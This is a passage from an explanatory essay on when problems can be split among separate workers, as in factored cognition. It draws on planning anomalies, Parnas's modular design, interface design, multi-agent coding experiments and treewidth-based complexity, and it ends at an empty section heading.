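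The Tower of Hanoi has subgoals that are serializable but not independent. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A player who places the largest disc first, then the next largest, and so on, never has to undo a finished subgoal, but one who starts by putting the smallest disc on its final peg will have to move it again to make room for the others. With three discs placed from largest to smallest, the subgoals take four moves, two moves and one move.

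Knowing the right order doesn't always help the solver. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, describe a program that found this order automatically and gave it to two planning programs. With three discs, one planner's solving time fell from 8 seconds to 0.25. With seven discs, the other planner found the same plan with or without the order, but took 2,340 seconds with it and 69 seconds without it. Koehler and Hoffmann could not explain this slowdown, which they found in no other kind of problem.

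Rubik's Cube is the standard non-serializable case. After putting some of the small cubes in place, a player generally has to move them again to position the rest. Korf also tested four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of small cubes already in the right place, on the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 version, which has 3,674,160 states. He compared each measure with the number of moves each state is from the solution, and none was useful. The average state is 8.76 moves from the solution, and states with almost any given score averaged within 10 percent of that. The states that seemed closest to being solved were further away than average.

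People still solve the cube, and Korf's program did so by changing the moves instead of the subgoals. Its moves are macros, fixed sequences of twists that each put one more small cube in place. A macro disturbs the finished part of the cube but restores it by the end, so the solver can treat the subgoals as if they were serializable. The saving is like the one from the clicking safe, because the number of macros is the *sum* of the numbers needed for each subgoal, while the number of states is their *product*.

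The macros divide the solving among subgoals, but finding them requires seeing the whole cube. Workers who had to find the macros while seeing only one face each could not tell how their twists changed the rest of the cube. A program that searches backwards from the solved cube can find a complete set in about the time it would take to solve one scrambled cube by search. A worker who has the table of macros then needs only the next subgoal and the present state of the cube.

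### Three blocks

A much smaller problem shows how subgoals can clash even when each is easy. Gerald Sussman used it in 1973 to describe the limits of his planning program HACKER, and it became known as the Sussman anomaly. Blocks A and B sit on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A player may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

The goal has two subgoals, A on B and B on C. The table compares the shortest solution with what happens when a player achieves one subgoal by the shortest route before thinking about the other.

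| Move | Starting with A on B | Starting with B on C | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | A onto B | |
| 5 | A onto B | A to the table | |
| 6 | | B onto C | |
| 7 | | A onto B | |

In the first attempt, the player gets A onto B in two moves. But B can't move with A on top of it, so the player has to take the tower apart to put B on C. In the second, the player puts B on C at once, but C is still on A, and the player can't free A without removing both. In either order, the player has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois use the problem as an example of why strictly hierarchical planning doesn't always work.

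The shortest solution achieves the subgoals one after the other. It puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The plan depends on the first move, but someone who only wants B on C has no reason to make it, because nothing is on top of B or C. The subgoals can therefore be achieved in sequence without undoing either one, but the person working on the first has to know about the second to find that sequence.

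For workers who don't know the larger task, the existence of a good order isn't enough. Arizona State University's *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines two goals as trivially serializable if every plan for one of them, within the class of plans a solver considers, can be extended to a plan for both. The first worker can then choose any of those plans. The three blocks fail this test because the obvious one-move plan for B on C must be undone before the other goal can be reached.

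Tate's *Interacting Goals and Their Use* (1975) showed how a program could use the conflict between subgoals to find a shorter plan. An earlier planner, STRIPS, produces the five-move solution without detecting that it has undone its first subgoal. HACKER detects this and tries the other order, but when that fails too, it allows the subgoal to be undone and produces the same five-move plan. Tate's program, INTERPLAN, tries both orders and identifies the step that caused the failure in the second, which was clearing A. It then moves that step ahead of putting B on C and finds the three-move solution. To do this, one program must have access to both subgoals and the steps towards each of them.

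Suppose instead that a person in Ought's tree gives the subgoals to two assistants. One reports that A can be put on B by moving C to the table and then A onto B. The other reports that B can be put on C in one move. Together these are the three moves of the shortest solution, but carrying out one report after the other fails in either order. The person has to insert the second assistant's move between the first assistant's two moves. The work can therefore be divided, provided the assistants return their steps, rather than only confirming that the subgoals can be achieved, and the person combining the steps knows how they affect each other.

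How serious the anomaly is depends partly on the choice of subgoals. Korf observed that the clash disappears if the player adds a third subgoal, which is to have the bottom block, C, on the table. The player can then build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything, and a worker who receives these subgoals one at a time doesn't need to know about the others. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, found that deadlocks, in which blocks stand in one another's way, are what make finding the shortest plan hard in general, rather than clashes like Sussman's. If a problem has no deadlocks, a simple step-by-step strategy finds the shortest plan even if the problem has Sussman-type clashes. Sussman's three-block problem is trivial for someone who looks at the whole tower, and the difficulty comes from considering the subgoals separately.

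Some clashes leave a planner with no plan to repair. In Tate's example, a computer has to swap the numbers in two registers, each of which stores a single value. Copying either number into the other register destroys the number already there. Tate noted that such interactions can prevent a planner like STRIPS from finding any solution. Saving one number in a third register first solves the problem, but neither copying task requires this on its own.

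### Dividing a question among separate workers

Subgoals can also help one another, and separate workers lose that help. Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, argued that planning research had paid too little attention to cases where achieving one condition makes another easier to achieve. For example, in a problem about changing tyres, Koehler and Hoffmann's program put all the goals of mounting a wheel ahead of all the goals of tightening its nuts. The planner met every goal without undoing another, but it jacked up each car hub to mount the wheel, lowered it, and later raised nearly every hub again to tighten the nuts. Similarly, two workers on a research question might each read the same long report to find different facts.

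Results on a large set of planning problems suggest that much of the difficulty lies in combining goals. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard test problems with several goals into 37,921 problems with one goal each. They then used a search that isn't guided by the goal and keeps a new state only if it contains a fact, or a small combination of facts, that hasn't appeared earlier in the search. Averaged across problem types, tracking single facts or pairs of facts was enough for 88 percent of the single goals. The search solved 34,627 of the single-goal problems, while breadth-first search solved 8,762 within the same time and memory limits.

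Lipovetzky and Geffner then tried to solve the original problems one goal at a time, with a test at each step to rule out states from which an achieved goal would have to be undone. This method solved all 50 problems with blocks, and its plans averaged 48 steps, compared with 123 for a standard search guided by estimates of the distance to the goal. But it solved none of the 20 NoMystery problems, in which a truck delivers packages on a limited supply of fuel, although each goal had been easy on its own. Each delivery uses fuel that the others need, so a good plan has to combine trips. The standard search solved only 6 of the 20.

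When separate workers each answer part of a question, an answer is undone if a later answer removes an assumption behind it. Suppose several people plan a clinical trial. One looks up how many patients died in earlier trials of the same drug. That answer stays valid whatever the others decide, like one of Hora's subassemblies, and the person can check it against the published reports. Another works out how many patients the new trial needs. This depends on what the trial will measure, since a trial that counts deaths usually needs far more patients than one that measures blood pressure. So the planners can choose the measurement first, then the number of patients, and then calculate the cost.

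This order works as long as the cost stays within the grant. If the cost exceeds the grant, the planners have to return to the measurement and redo everything that depended on it, so the three subquestions are no longer serializable in that order. The worker who chose the measurement could have prevented this only by knowing the size of the grant and roughly what each patient would cost. A larger grant would remove the conflict without changing any of the subquestions, so the wording of a question doesn't always reveal whether its parts will conflict.

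No quick general method can determine in advance whether a problem has a workable order either. Bylander (1992) proved in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* that deciding whether a problem can be solved one variable at a time, without disturbing earlier ones, is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Koehler and Hoffmann proved that deciding whether one goal should come before another is at least as hard, and so as hard in general as planning itself. Their program uses fast tests that miss some orderings. These results concern the worst case, and people often find workable orders for familiar tasks. But for an unfamiliar question, finding an order in which separate workers can proceed may take as much thought as answering it.

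## What makes an interface narrow?

A player cannot change how the pieces of a Rubik's Cube affect one another, but people who design a program, a machine or an organisation can decide where each part ends and what its makers may assume about the rest. Modular design uses this freedom to make a system nearly decomposable, by dividing it into modules, which are parts that people can design or change without knowing how the others work inside.

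### Two ways to split one program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas split one small program in two ways. The program makes a keyword-in-context index, which lists every line of a text once for each word in it, so readers can find the line under any of its words. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then sorts the results alphabetically. From the line "walls leak heat", it produces "heat walls leak", "leak heat walls" and "walls leak heat".

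The conventional split follows the steps of the work. An input module reads the lines into memory and packs four characters into each unit of storage. A shift module makes a table of where each shifted line starts, a sort module puts the table in alphabetical order, an output module prints the lines, and a control module runs the other four in turn. Small experiments suggested that most programmers would divide the program roughly like this. Because the sort module receives only a table of addresses, its programmer has to know how the input module packed the characters in order to compare two lines.

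Parnas's alternative adds a line storage module, which keeps the text and answers requests such as "the third character of the second word in line 7". The shift module answers the same kind of request about the shifted lines, as if they were all stored. The sort module reports which shifted line comes at each position in the sorted order. Programmers of the other modules don't need to know how the lines are stored or when the sorting happens. Parnas called this information hiding, because each module contains a design decision that the rest of the program does not depend on.

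Parnas listed five decisions that someone might later want to change. The table shows which modules a programmer would have to rewrite.

| Change | Split by steps | Split by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A different input format | Input | Input |
| Not keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing the characters differently | Every module | Line storage |
| Storing the shifted lines in full instead of a table | Shift, sort, output | Shift |
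| Sorting gradually instead of all at once | Sort, output | Sort |

Both splits have small, clearly defined parts, but only the split by hidden decisions has narrow interfaces. In the split by steps, the programmers have to design the tables together before they can work separately, and designing them is a major part of the whole job. In the split by hidden decisions, they need to agree on little more than the names and contents of the requests. This split also makes each module easier to understand on its own, which matters for factored cognition because people are meant to supervise the individual steps.

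Parnas pointed out that the two splits might use identical data formats and methods, in which case they would produce the same program once a computer assembled the code. An interface can therefore be wide or narrow depending on how people divide the work, even when the finished system is the same.

A narrow interface can also require many requests. The sort module has to request characters one by one instead of reading them from a table, and Parnas warned that these requests could slow the program down. He proposed a tool that would copy the requested code directly into place. Workers in Ought's tree have no such tool, and each request uses one of their 100 questions. They may do better with a somewhat wider interface that gives them more information at once.

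Parnas later found that his own shift module revealed too much, which he called a design error. Its specification fixed the order of the shifted lines. This ruled out a version that produced them in alphabetical order, which would have left the sort module with nothing to do.

His general advice was to start from a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to build a module around each. He thought it was almost always a mistake to start from a flowchart of the steps. He also observed that a program can have a clear hierarchy, in which higher modules use lower ones, and still expose important design decisions in its interfaces. Similarly, a tree of subquestions is always a hierarchy, but the interfaces between the questions may not be narrow.

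### Coupling and cohesion

*Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) gave programmers a vocabulary for comparing ways to split a program into modules. It defines coupling as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. Strong coupling makes it harder to understand or change one module without looking at the other. Coupling depends on how complicated the connection is, whether it refers to a module as a whole or to something inside it, and what passes through it. Passing data creates less coupling than passing instructions about how the other module should work.

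One of their examples is a module that reads a line from a computer terminal and needs the terminal's address. If it looks up the address inside the module that called it, another module that has to read from a different terminal must change the address there, and the original caller may then read from the wrong terminal. Sending the address with each request avoids this. Telling an assistant in a subquestion to make "the usual assumptions" has the same fault, because the assumptions are in the asker's head or workspace, not in the question.

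Shared data couples modules even if they have nothing else in common. If *M* modules share *N* variables, an error or change can spread along *NM*(*M* − 1) paths. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths, and ten modules would have 2,250. Most of these paths may never cause trouble, but a programmer who changes a shared variable has to consider them. A notebook shared by all the workers on a question would create the same difficulty, although they would not have to pass everything through the person above them.

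Cohesion measures how closely the contents of a single module belong together. Stevens and colleagues ranked it on a six-step scale, from contents grouped by coincidence to contents that all serve one function. A module made from consecutive steps of a flowchart ranks just below the top. They suggested testing a module by describing its purpose in a sentence. If the sentence needs two verbs, or words such as "then" and "after", the module probably does more than one job.

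The same test works for subquestions. "Find the number of patients and then check it against the grant" contains two tasks that might be given to different people. But the test doesn't show whether the two answers depend on each other. Stevens and colleagues also advised designers to work together on a chart of the whole program, because people who design its branches separately may make incompatible decisions.

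### Design rules and the cost of fixing them too soon

Most design decisions can stay hidden only if everyone respects the few visible ones. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School call these visible decisions design rules. The podcast The Innovation Show summarises Baldwin's definition of a design rule as a formal, explicit constraint that lets people who took no part in the original design make things compatible with it. For example, a company can make a lamp that fits a standard socket without consulting the electrician who wired the house.

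Their main case is IBM's System/360, a 1960s family of computers. According to a passage from their book in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), earlier designs were so interdependent that engineers had to design each new computer from the ground up. IBM instead fixed rules for the whole family, including a common set of instructions for programs. Engineers could then build faster circuits to carry out an instruction without forcing customers to rewrite their software. Other companies could also specialise in single modules, and the industry gradually split into many such firms (Colfer and Baldwin, *The mirroring hypothesis*, 2016).

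The programmers who wrote the operating system for these computers took the opposite approach. Their manager, Fred Brooks, let them all see the whole code and called hiding it a "recipe for disaster", since people rarely define interfaces completely and precisely. He conceded in 1995 that Parnas had been right, according to Lattix's *Encapsulation and open source*. But his reason for openness still applies wherever an interface is incomplete, because someone who can see the other module can find what the interface omits.

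Designers can write good rules only after they learn which parts depend on one another and why. Colfer and Baldwin identified ten studies in which firms suffered because they divided the work before they knew this. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford tried to hand the design and testing of whole sections of its cars to suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the firms had to start again, this time with face-to-face meetings and daily phone calls.

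### Leaks and translation

Even a good interface leaves out details that occasionally matter. Joel on Software's *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002) proposes that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some degree. An abstraction here is a simplified view of something complicated. For example, the internet protocol TCP makes an unreliable network look reliable by checking what arrives and resending missing data, so a programmer can usually forget about the network. But if someone cuts the cable, nothing arrives, and if the network is overloaded, everything slows down.

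SQL, a language for querying databases, has a less obvious leak. Users state what they want, and the database software works out how to find it. On some systems, though, a query that requires *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* runs much faster if the user adds *a* = *c*, which already follows from the other two. Both versions return the same answer, but someone who wants to know why the first is slow has to learn how the database works. Joel on Software concludes that abstractions save time working but not time learning.

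The law of leaky abstractions is a generalisation from examples, and most people use TCP every day without noticing any leaks. The harm from a leak depends on how often it occurs and whether anyone can detect it. A cut cable causes an obvious failure, whereas a summary of a lemma may look complete even when it omits a condition.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* (2020) that good interfaces are hard to make because the two sides often have different structures, and someone has to translate between them. One of his examples is the design writer Don Norman's refrigerator. One control was labelled for the freezer and the other for fresh food, but each affected both compartments, because one set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments.

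Suppose, to simplify, that one control sets the total cooling and the other sets the freezer's share. With a total of 10 units and a share of 60 percent, the freezer gets 6 units and the fresh food 4. To give the freezer 7 units without changing the fresh food's 4, the owner has to raise the total to 11 and the share to about 64 percent. If two people each looked after one compartment, they would keep changing the cooling in each other's. A device that let them enter the two amounts and calculated the total and the share would separate their tasks without changing the machinery. They would still conflict if together they asked for more cooling than the machine could supply.

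For complicated systems such as law or software, the translator is usually a human expert. Wentworth takes the large sums people pay lawyers, accountants and programmers as evidence that such interfaces are scarce, though this is a loose measure because the fees also pay for work other than translation. A conversation he overheard is more direct evidence. A designer asked an engineer to put something at the top of a web page and leave the rest where it was. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, but the engineer's built them from the top down, so anything the engineer added at the top pushed everything else down. They argued for about half an hour, although they could talk as much as they liked.

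Copies of one person, as in HCH, would at least use words the same way, though they would still know different things about the task.

### Do organisations copy what they build?

Two parts rarely fit together by chance, so their makers usually have to agree on an interface first. The programmer Melvin Conway concluded from this in 1968 that organisations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. The broader mirroring hypothesis predicts that people who work on interdependent parts will be the ones with close ties, such as regular communication or a common employer. Researchers can test it by comparing a table of technical dependencies, called a design structure matrix, with a table of the ties between people.

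Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies. Of these, 68 examined whether mirroring occurs.

| Studies of | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries | 35 | 11 | 4 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The other 74 studies were about how well mirrored and unmirrored organisations performed, and 64 of them concerned firms. Mirrored firms did well in 21 studies and badly in 6, while unmirrored firms did well in 13 and badly in 10. In another 20, firms did well with partial mirroring, meaning they kept up their knowledge of parts that other people made. No study found that partial mirroring failed, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect this is because researchers prefer to study successful firms.

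Firms can also mirror a design too closely. Makers of the photolithographic equipment used in chip production organised themselves so thoroughly around the existing design that they failed to see the advantages of arranging the parts differently. Leo (2022) reports in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* that evidence against mirroring has grown since the review.

Most of the open collaborative projects produced software. Their contributors can usually read the whole program, change a small piece and see at once whether it still works, so they can learn from the program much of what they would otherwise have to ask one another. In some programming contests, entrants could copy and alter their rivals' code, and the winning entry combined the work of dozens of people. This is close to the opposite of Ought's isolated workspaces, where neighbouring assistants can't agree on an interface and the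 person above them has to provide it.

### Questions as interfaces

In factored cognition, the interface consists of the subquestion and the form of its answer. Someone has to design both before the assistant starts work. Experiments with AI coding agents suggest that this design strongly affects whether the parts fit together. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), separate agents wrote parts of a program from specifications of varying completeness. The parts worked together 58.2 percent of the time with the most detailed specification and 24.6 percent with the least detailed. The better interface more than doubled the success rate, but a single agent with the full specification still did better, succeeding 89 percent of the time.

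Missing requirements may also be discovered late. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an agent that did not receive all the information it needed for its part. The first test of the combined program then produced nine failures, which the main agent had to sort out.

An interface that changes during the work causes similar trouble. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) used code from Django, a framework for building websites, to construct tasks in which one agent changed code that another relied on. In 97 percent of runs, the agents' changes worked separately but failed in combination. A message describing the completed change fixed 82 percent of runs. However, only one of 834 runs on real pairs of changes to Django showed such a conflict, perhaps because human reviewers had dealt with most conflicts before accepting the changes. The experiment therefore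 shows how damaging an unannounced change can be, but doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

Parnas's method suggests better questions for planning the clinical trial whose cost exceeded the grant. The planners had split the work into steps, which were choosing a measurement, calculating the number of patients and estimating the cost. The person in charge could instead ask one assistant how many patients the trial would need for each of several measurements. Suppose it would need 8,000 patients to measure deaths, 3,000 to measure heart attacks and 200 to measure blood pressure, and another assistant estimates $5,000 per patient. The trials would cost $40 million, $15 million and $1 million. With a grant of $20 million, the person can rule out the trial that measures deaths without asking anyone to redo their work.

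The interface now contains three patient counts instead of one, but neither assistant needs to know the size of the grant or which measurement the planners will choose. If the cost per patient also depends on the measurement, both assistants need the same list of measurements, which then becomes a small design rule.

This works only if the person knows in advance that the measurement may have to change, and which alternatives are worth listing. Parnas could list the likely changes to his index program because it was small and he understood it well. Someone with 15 minutes and an unfamiliar question may not be able to. They could ask an assistant how to divide the question, but the assistant would need to understand the whole problem, so this is not a self-contained subtask. In Colfer and Baldwin's review, firms that combined other companies' parts into a finished product needed knowledge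 well beyond the work they did themselves. In Ought's tree, the person who writes the subquestions has the same role as these firms, but often sees only a subquestion that someone else wrote.

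## Which problem structures can be split, and at what price?

In the clinical trial with the $20 million grant, asking for three patient counts instead of one let an assistant finish before anyone had chosen a measurement. The number of such answers a split requires depends on how the parts of the problem affect one another. People can often calculate this number when they can write the problem down exactly.

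A problem can be described by its variables, each with a few possible values, and its constraints, which rule out some combinations of values or penalize them. The constraint graph has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a constraint. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that has to schedule separate meetings for Alice with Bob and with Charlie. Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. In a simple version of the graph, the variables are the times of the two meetings, and a line joins them because Alice can't attend both at once. An agent that scheduled Charlie's meeting without knowing about Bob's might choose the afternoon and leave no time for Bob.

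### Independent choices, chains and trees

A problem with 22 yes-or-no choices has 2^22 = 4,194,304 combinations, and a solver who knows nothing about its structure may have to try them all. If no constraint links the choices, the solver can settle each one separately, in 22 × 2 = 44 trials. If the choices form two unconnected groups of 11, the solver needs 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 trials. In both cases the possibilities add up instead of multiplying, as with the dials of the clicking safe. But according to *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, solvers can't choose which subproblems are independent, because that depends on the problem.

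Now suppose the choices form a chain, in which each affects only its neighbours. An engineer has to choose asphalt or concrete for each of a road's 22 stretches. Prices differ from stretch to stretch, and every joint between asphalt and concrete adds $2 million. The first three stretches cost the following amounts, in millions of dollars.

| | Stretch 1 | Stretch 2 | Stretch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
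| **Asphalt** | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **Concrete** | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The cheapest way to build the first two stretches is asphalt then concrete, which costs 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 including the joint. If the second stretch has to be asphalt, the cheapest total is 7. The engineer for stretch 3 needs both totals. With asphalt on stretch 3, the whole road costs 7 + 1 = 8 if stretch 2 is also asphalt and 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 if it is concrete, so the cheapest three-stretch road doesn't begin with the cheapest two-stretch road.

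This method is called dynamic programming. At each new stretch, the engineer compares four combinations (two materials here and two on the previous stretch) and passes on two totals, however long the road already is. Those totals are all the next engineer needs to know about the earlier stretches. The whole road takes 21 × 4 = 84 comparisons, and a road of 10,000 stretches would take 39,996.

The method also works when the road branches like a tree. The engineers start at the ends of the branches and work inwards. At each junction, they receive two totals from each branch and add them up, so 22 stretches still take 84 comparisons. Ought's tree of workers could solve such a problem if each assistant returned the best result for every possible choice at the junction. If an assistant returned only the best result overall, the asker might have to repeat the question later.

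### Treewidth

Most constraint graphs contain loops. To apply the same method, a solver can group the variables into overlapping bags and arrange the bags in a tree. Every variable must be in at least one bag, and any two variables that share a constraint must be together in at least one. The bags that contain a given variable must also form a connected part of the tree, so that two distant workers can't give it different values unnoticed. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one. The treewidth of the graph is the smallest width that any such arrangement achieves, which is 1 if the graph is a tree.

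If the road is a ring, stretch 22 also touches stretch 1. The engineers can keep stretch 1 in every bag, using the bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and so on up to {1, 21, 22}. Each of the 20 bags has eight combinations, for a total of 160. The ring was hard for workers with random acquaintances, but it is easy when someone can assign the work along the ring.

Within a bag, the solver has to consider every combination of values, because any of them might be the one that fits the rest of the problem. A bag of *k* + 1 variables with *d* values each has *d*^(*k*+1) combinations. The solver goes through each bag once, and *n* variables need at most *n* bags, so the total time is at most proportional to *n* × *d*^(*k*+1). *The tractability of CSP classes defined by forbidden patterns* (2011) calls this bound classical. It grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the width *k*.

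| Width | 1,000 yes-or-no variables | 2,000 yes-or-no variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 million | 4.1 million |
| 20 | 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 30 | 2.1 trillion | 4.3 trillion |

*Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) notes that the memory needed also grows exponentially with the size of the largest bag. If separate workers handle the bags, they have to exchange long messages, because a message between two bags has one entry for every setting of the variables they share.

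A graph can have a large treewidth even if each variable affects very few others. In a square grid of 100 by 100 variables, none has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth is 100. A solver would have to consider 2^101 combinations in the largest bag, whereas a chain with the same number of variables takes fewer than 40,000 comparisons. Counting each part's links is therefore not enough to show whether a problem can be split with little computation, because that also depends on how many variables a cut through the middle has to separate.

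No known method avoids exponential running time in general. Until 2026, many proofs that no such method exists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. Solving 3-SAT means finding yes-or-no values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of constraints, each on at most three variables. The conjecture was that the time this takes grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, with a computer-checked proof.

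Other assumptions still imply that running time must grow exponentially with treewidth. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, derives this from a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding *k* mutually linked points in a large graph. The result covers several problems, such as colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, many of the old exponents can be reduced at most slightly. The new algorithms also don't help with problems of realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

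Once someone has drawn the graph, a program can find a good arrangement of bags without much difficulty if the treewidth is small. For any fixed treewidth, the time needed is proportional to the size of the graph, according to *On the Subexponential Time Complexity of CSP* (2013). Drawing the graph is harder for an open research question, because nobody has a complete list of the variables and constraints.

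Zhou and colleagues tested whether such arrangements help language models, using logic puzzles told as stories, whose constraints they already knew. At each step, they gave the model either all the constraints or only those in the bag where its current answer violated a constraint. Giving only those in the bag raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3 to 58.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5 to 36.5 percent for Llama 3 70B, two models from 2024. But the same model received the whole story and its own earlier assignments in both versions, so the experiment shows a benefit from dividing the search and doesn't test workers who see only one part. They also point out that an ordinary constraint solver can solve these puzzles directly, and that people often can't fully express practical problems as constraints.

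### What shared choices cost

Suppose a city's transit plan comes down to 22 yes-or-no choices. Some, such as whether to build a central interchange, affect every district. The rest each affect only one of three districts and are divided equally among them. Once the shared choices are fixed, the districts are independent. The planners can therefore try every combination of the shared choices, find each district's best plan separately for that combination, add the three scores, and keep the overall plan with the highest total.

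If *k* choices are shared, each district has (22 − *k*)/3 choices of its own, and the number of trials is

2^*k* × 3 × 2^((22 − *k*)/3).

One shared choice has two settings. For each setting, each of the three districts tries 2^7 = 128 combinations, for a total of 2 × 3 × 128 = 768 trials.

| Shared choices | Choices per district | Total trials | Brute force takes | Scores each district reports |
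|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 768 | 5,461 times as many | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3,072 | 1,365 times as many | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 49,152 | 85 times as many | 1,024 |
| 16 | 2 | 786,432 | 5.3 times as many | 65,536 |
| 19 | 1 | 3,145,728 | 1.3 times as many | 524,288 |

Moving one choice from each of the three districts to the shared list multiplies the work by four. With 19 shared choices, the split saves only a quarter of the trials that brute force needs. If the districts worked at the same time, they would finish in a quarter of the time one solver needs for brute force, but each would have to report more than half a million scores even though it has only one choice of its own.

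In Ought's tree, a planner who asked each district about one setting at a time would reach the limit much sooner. Five shared choices have 32 settings and need 96 questions, which just fits the budget of 100, but six choices would need 192. The planner could instead ask each district for a complete table of scores, but a person with 15 minutes can't read a very long table.

Planners often fix the shared choices first, by guesswork or by authority, and then let the districts work separately. This takes only 384 trials when there is one shared choice, and fewer when there are more. But the planners may miss the best plan, and they won't learn how much better another setting of the shared choices would have been.

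### Strong coupling with few candidates

A solver wastes time going through every setting if most never matter. Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth*, note that if two values play the same role in every constraint, a solver can drop one. If four values form two interchangeable pairs, then at width 10 the factor in the running time falls from 4^10, about a million, to 2^10, about a thousand. The solver can also drop a value if another is always at least as good.

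Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, apply a similar idea to whole parts of a system. They write *C* for the number of configurations a part can have, and *C*′ for the number that are best for at least one state of the rest of the system. If *C*′ is 1, the same configuration is always best, and they call the part separable. If *C*′ equals *C*, any configuration might be best, and they call the system non-decomposable. They call the cases in between modular interdependency, where the best configuration depends on the rest of the system, but a worker who doesn't know the state of the rest can still narrow the choice to *C*′ candidates.

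Each dial of Simon's clicking safe is separable, and Watson and Pollack observe that hierarchy is useless for such parts. Suppose a safe has 100 dials in ten groups of ten, and a group makes an extra click when all its dials are right. The burglar needs about 5,000 trials on average with or without the extra click, because each dial already clicks when it is right. A second level helps the search only if solving the small parts leaves some interaction between them unresolved.

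Their test case, hierarchical if-and-only-if, is a rule for scoring rows of 0s and 1s whose length is a power of two. In a four-symbol row, each symbol scores 1 point, each half scores 2 more if its two symbols are equal, and the whole row scores 4 more if all four are equal. The rule continues in the same way for longer rows, with blocks of eight, sixteen and so on. The table gives the score of every four-symbol row.

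| Left pair | Right pair 00 | Right pair 01 | Right pair 10 | Right pair 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| **01** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **10** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **11** | 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The two pairs are strongly coupled, because the best left pair is 00 when the right pair is 00, and 11 when the right pair is 11. The left pair has four possible settings, but 01 and 10 are never best, so *C* is 4 and *C*′ is 2. A worker who sees only the left pair can find both candidates, because 00 and 11 each score 4 points on their own, while 01 and 10 each score 2.

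Each of two workers can therefore test four pairs and return 00 and 11, and a third person can test the four ways of combining them. That takes 12 tests instead of 16. The difference grows quickly with the length of the row, because a longer block still has only two candidates, all 0s and all 1s. A row of *N* symbols takes 4(*N* − 1) tests, so 16 symbols take 60 tests instead of 65,536, and 64 symbols take 252 instead of about 18 billion billion.

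This works only if the workers return both candidates. If each returned just one, chosen at random because the two score the same, the four pairs in a row of eight symbols would all agree only one time in eight. Improving the row one symbol at a time also fails. The row 0011 scores 8, and changing any one symbol lowers the score to 6. Watson and Pollack report that methods relying on small random changes take exponential time on this problem, while methods that exchange whole blocks between solutions can solve it in polynomial time under certain assumptions.

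Weak coupling is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for splitting a problem with little extra work. Even if the right answer to each part depends completely on the others, the split can still add little, provided that each worker can recognise a short list of candidates without knowing the rest. For example, the solver of the crossword clue about the bathhouse painting can pass on both answers that fit. If the scoring rule instead gave the left half points only for exactly copying the right half, any left half might turn out to be best. A worker on that half could rule out nothing, and the list of candidates would double with every extra symbol.

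The example also shows that treewidth depends on how people describe a problem. In the most direct description, one constraint involves all the symbols, so a row of 64 has the largest possible treewidth, 63. The treewidth falls to 2 if the solver adds a variable for each block to record whether the block is all 0s, all 1s or mixed, because each variable depends only on the two blocks below it. Korf's extra subgoal for the three blocks had a similar effect. In both cases, someone had to understand the problem well enough to see what to add.

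### What limited workers can settle in principle

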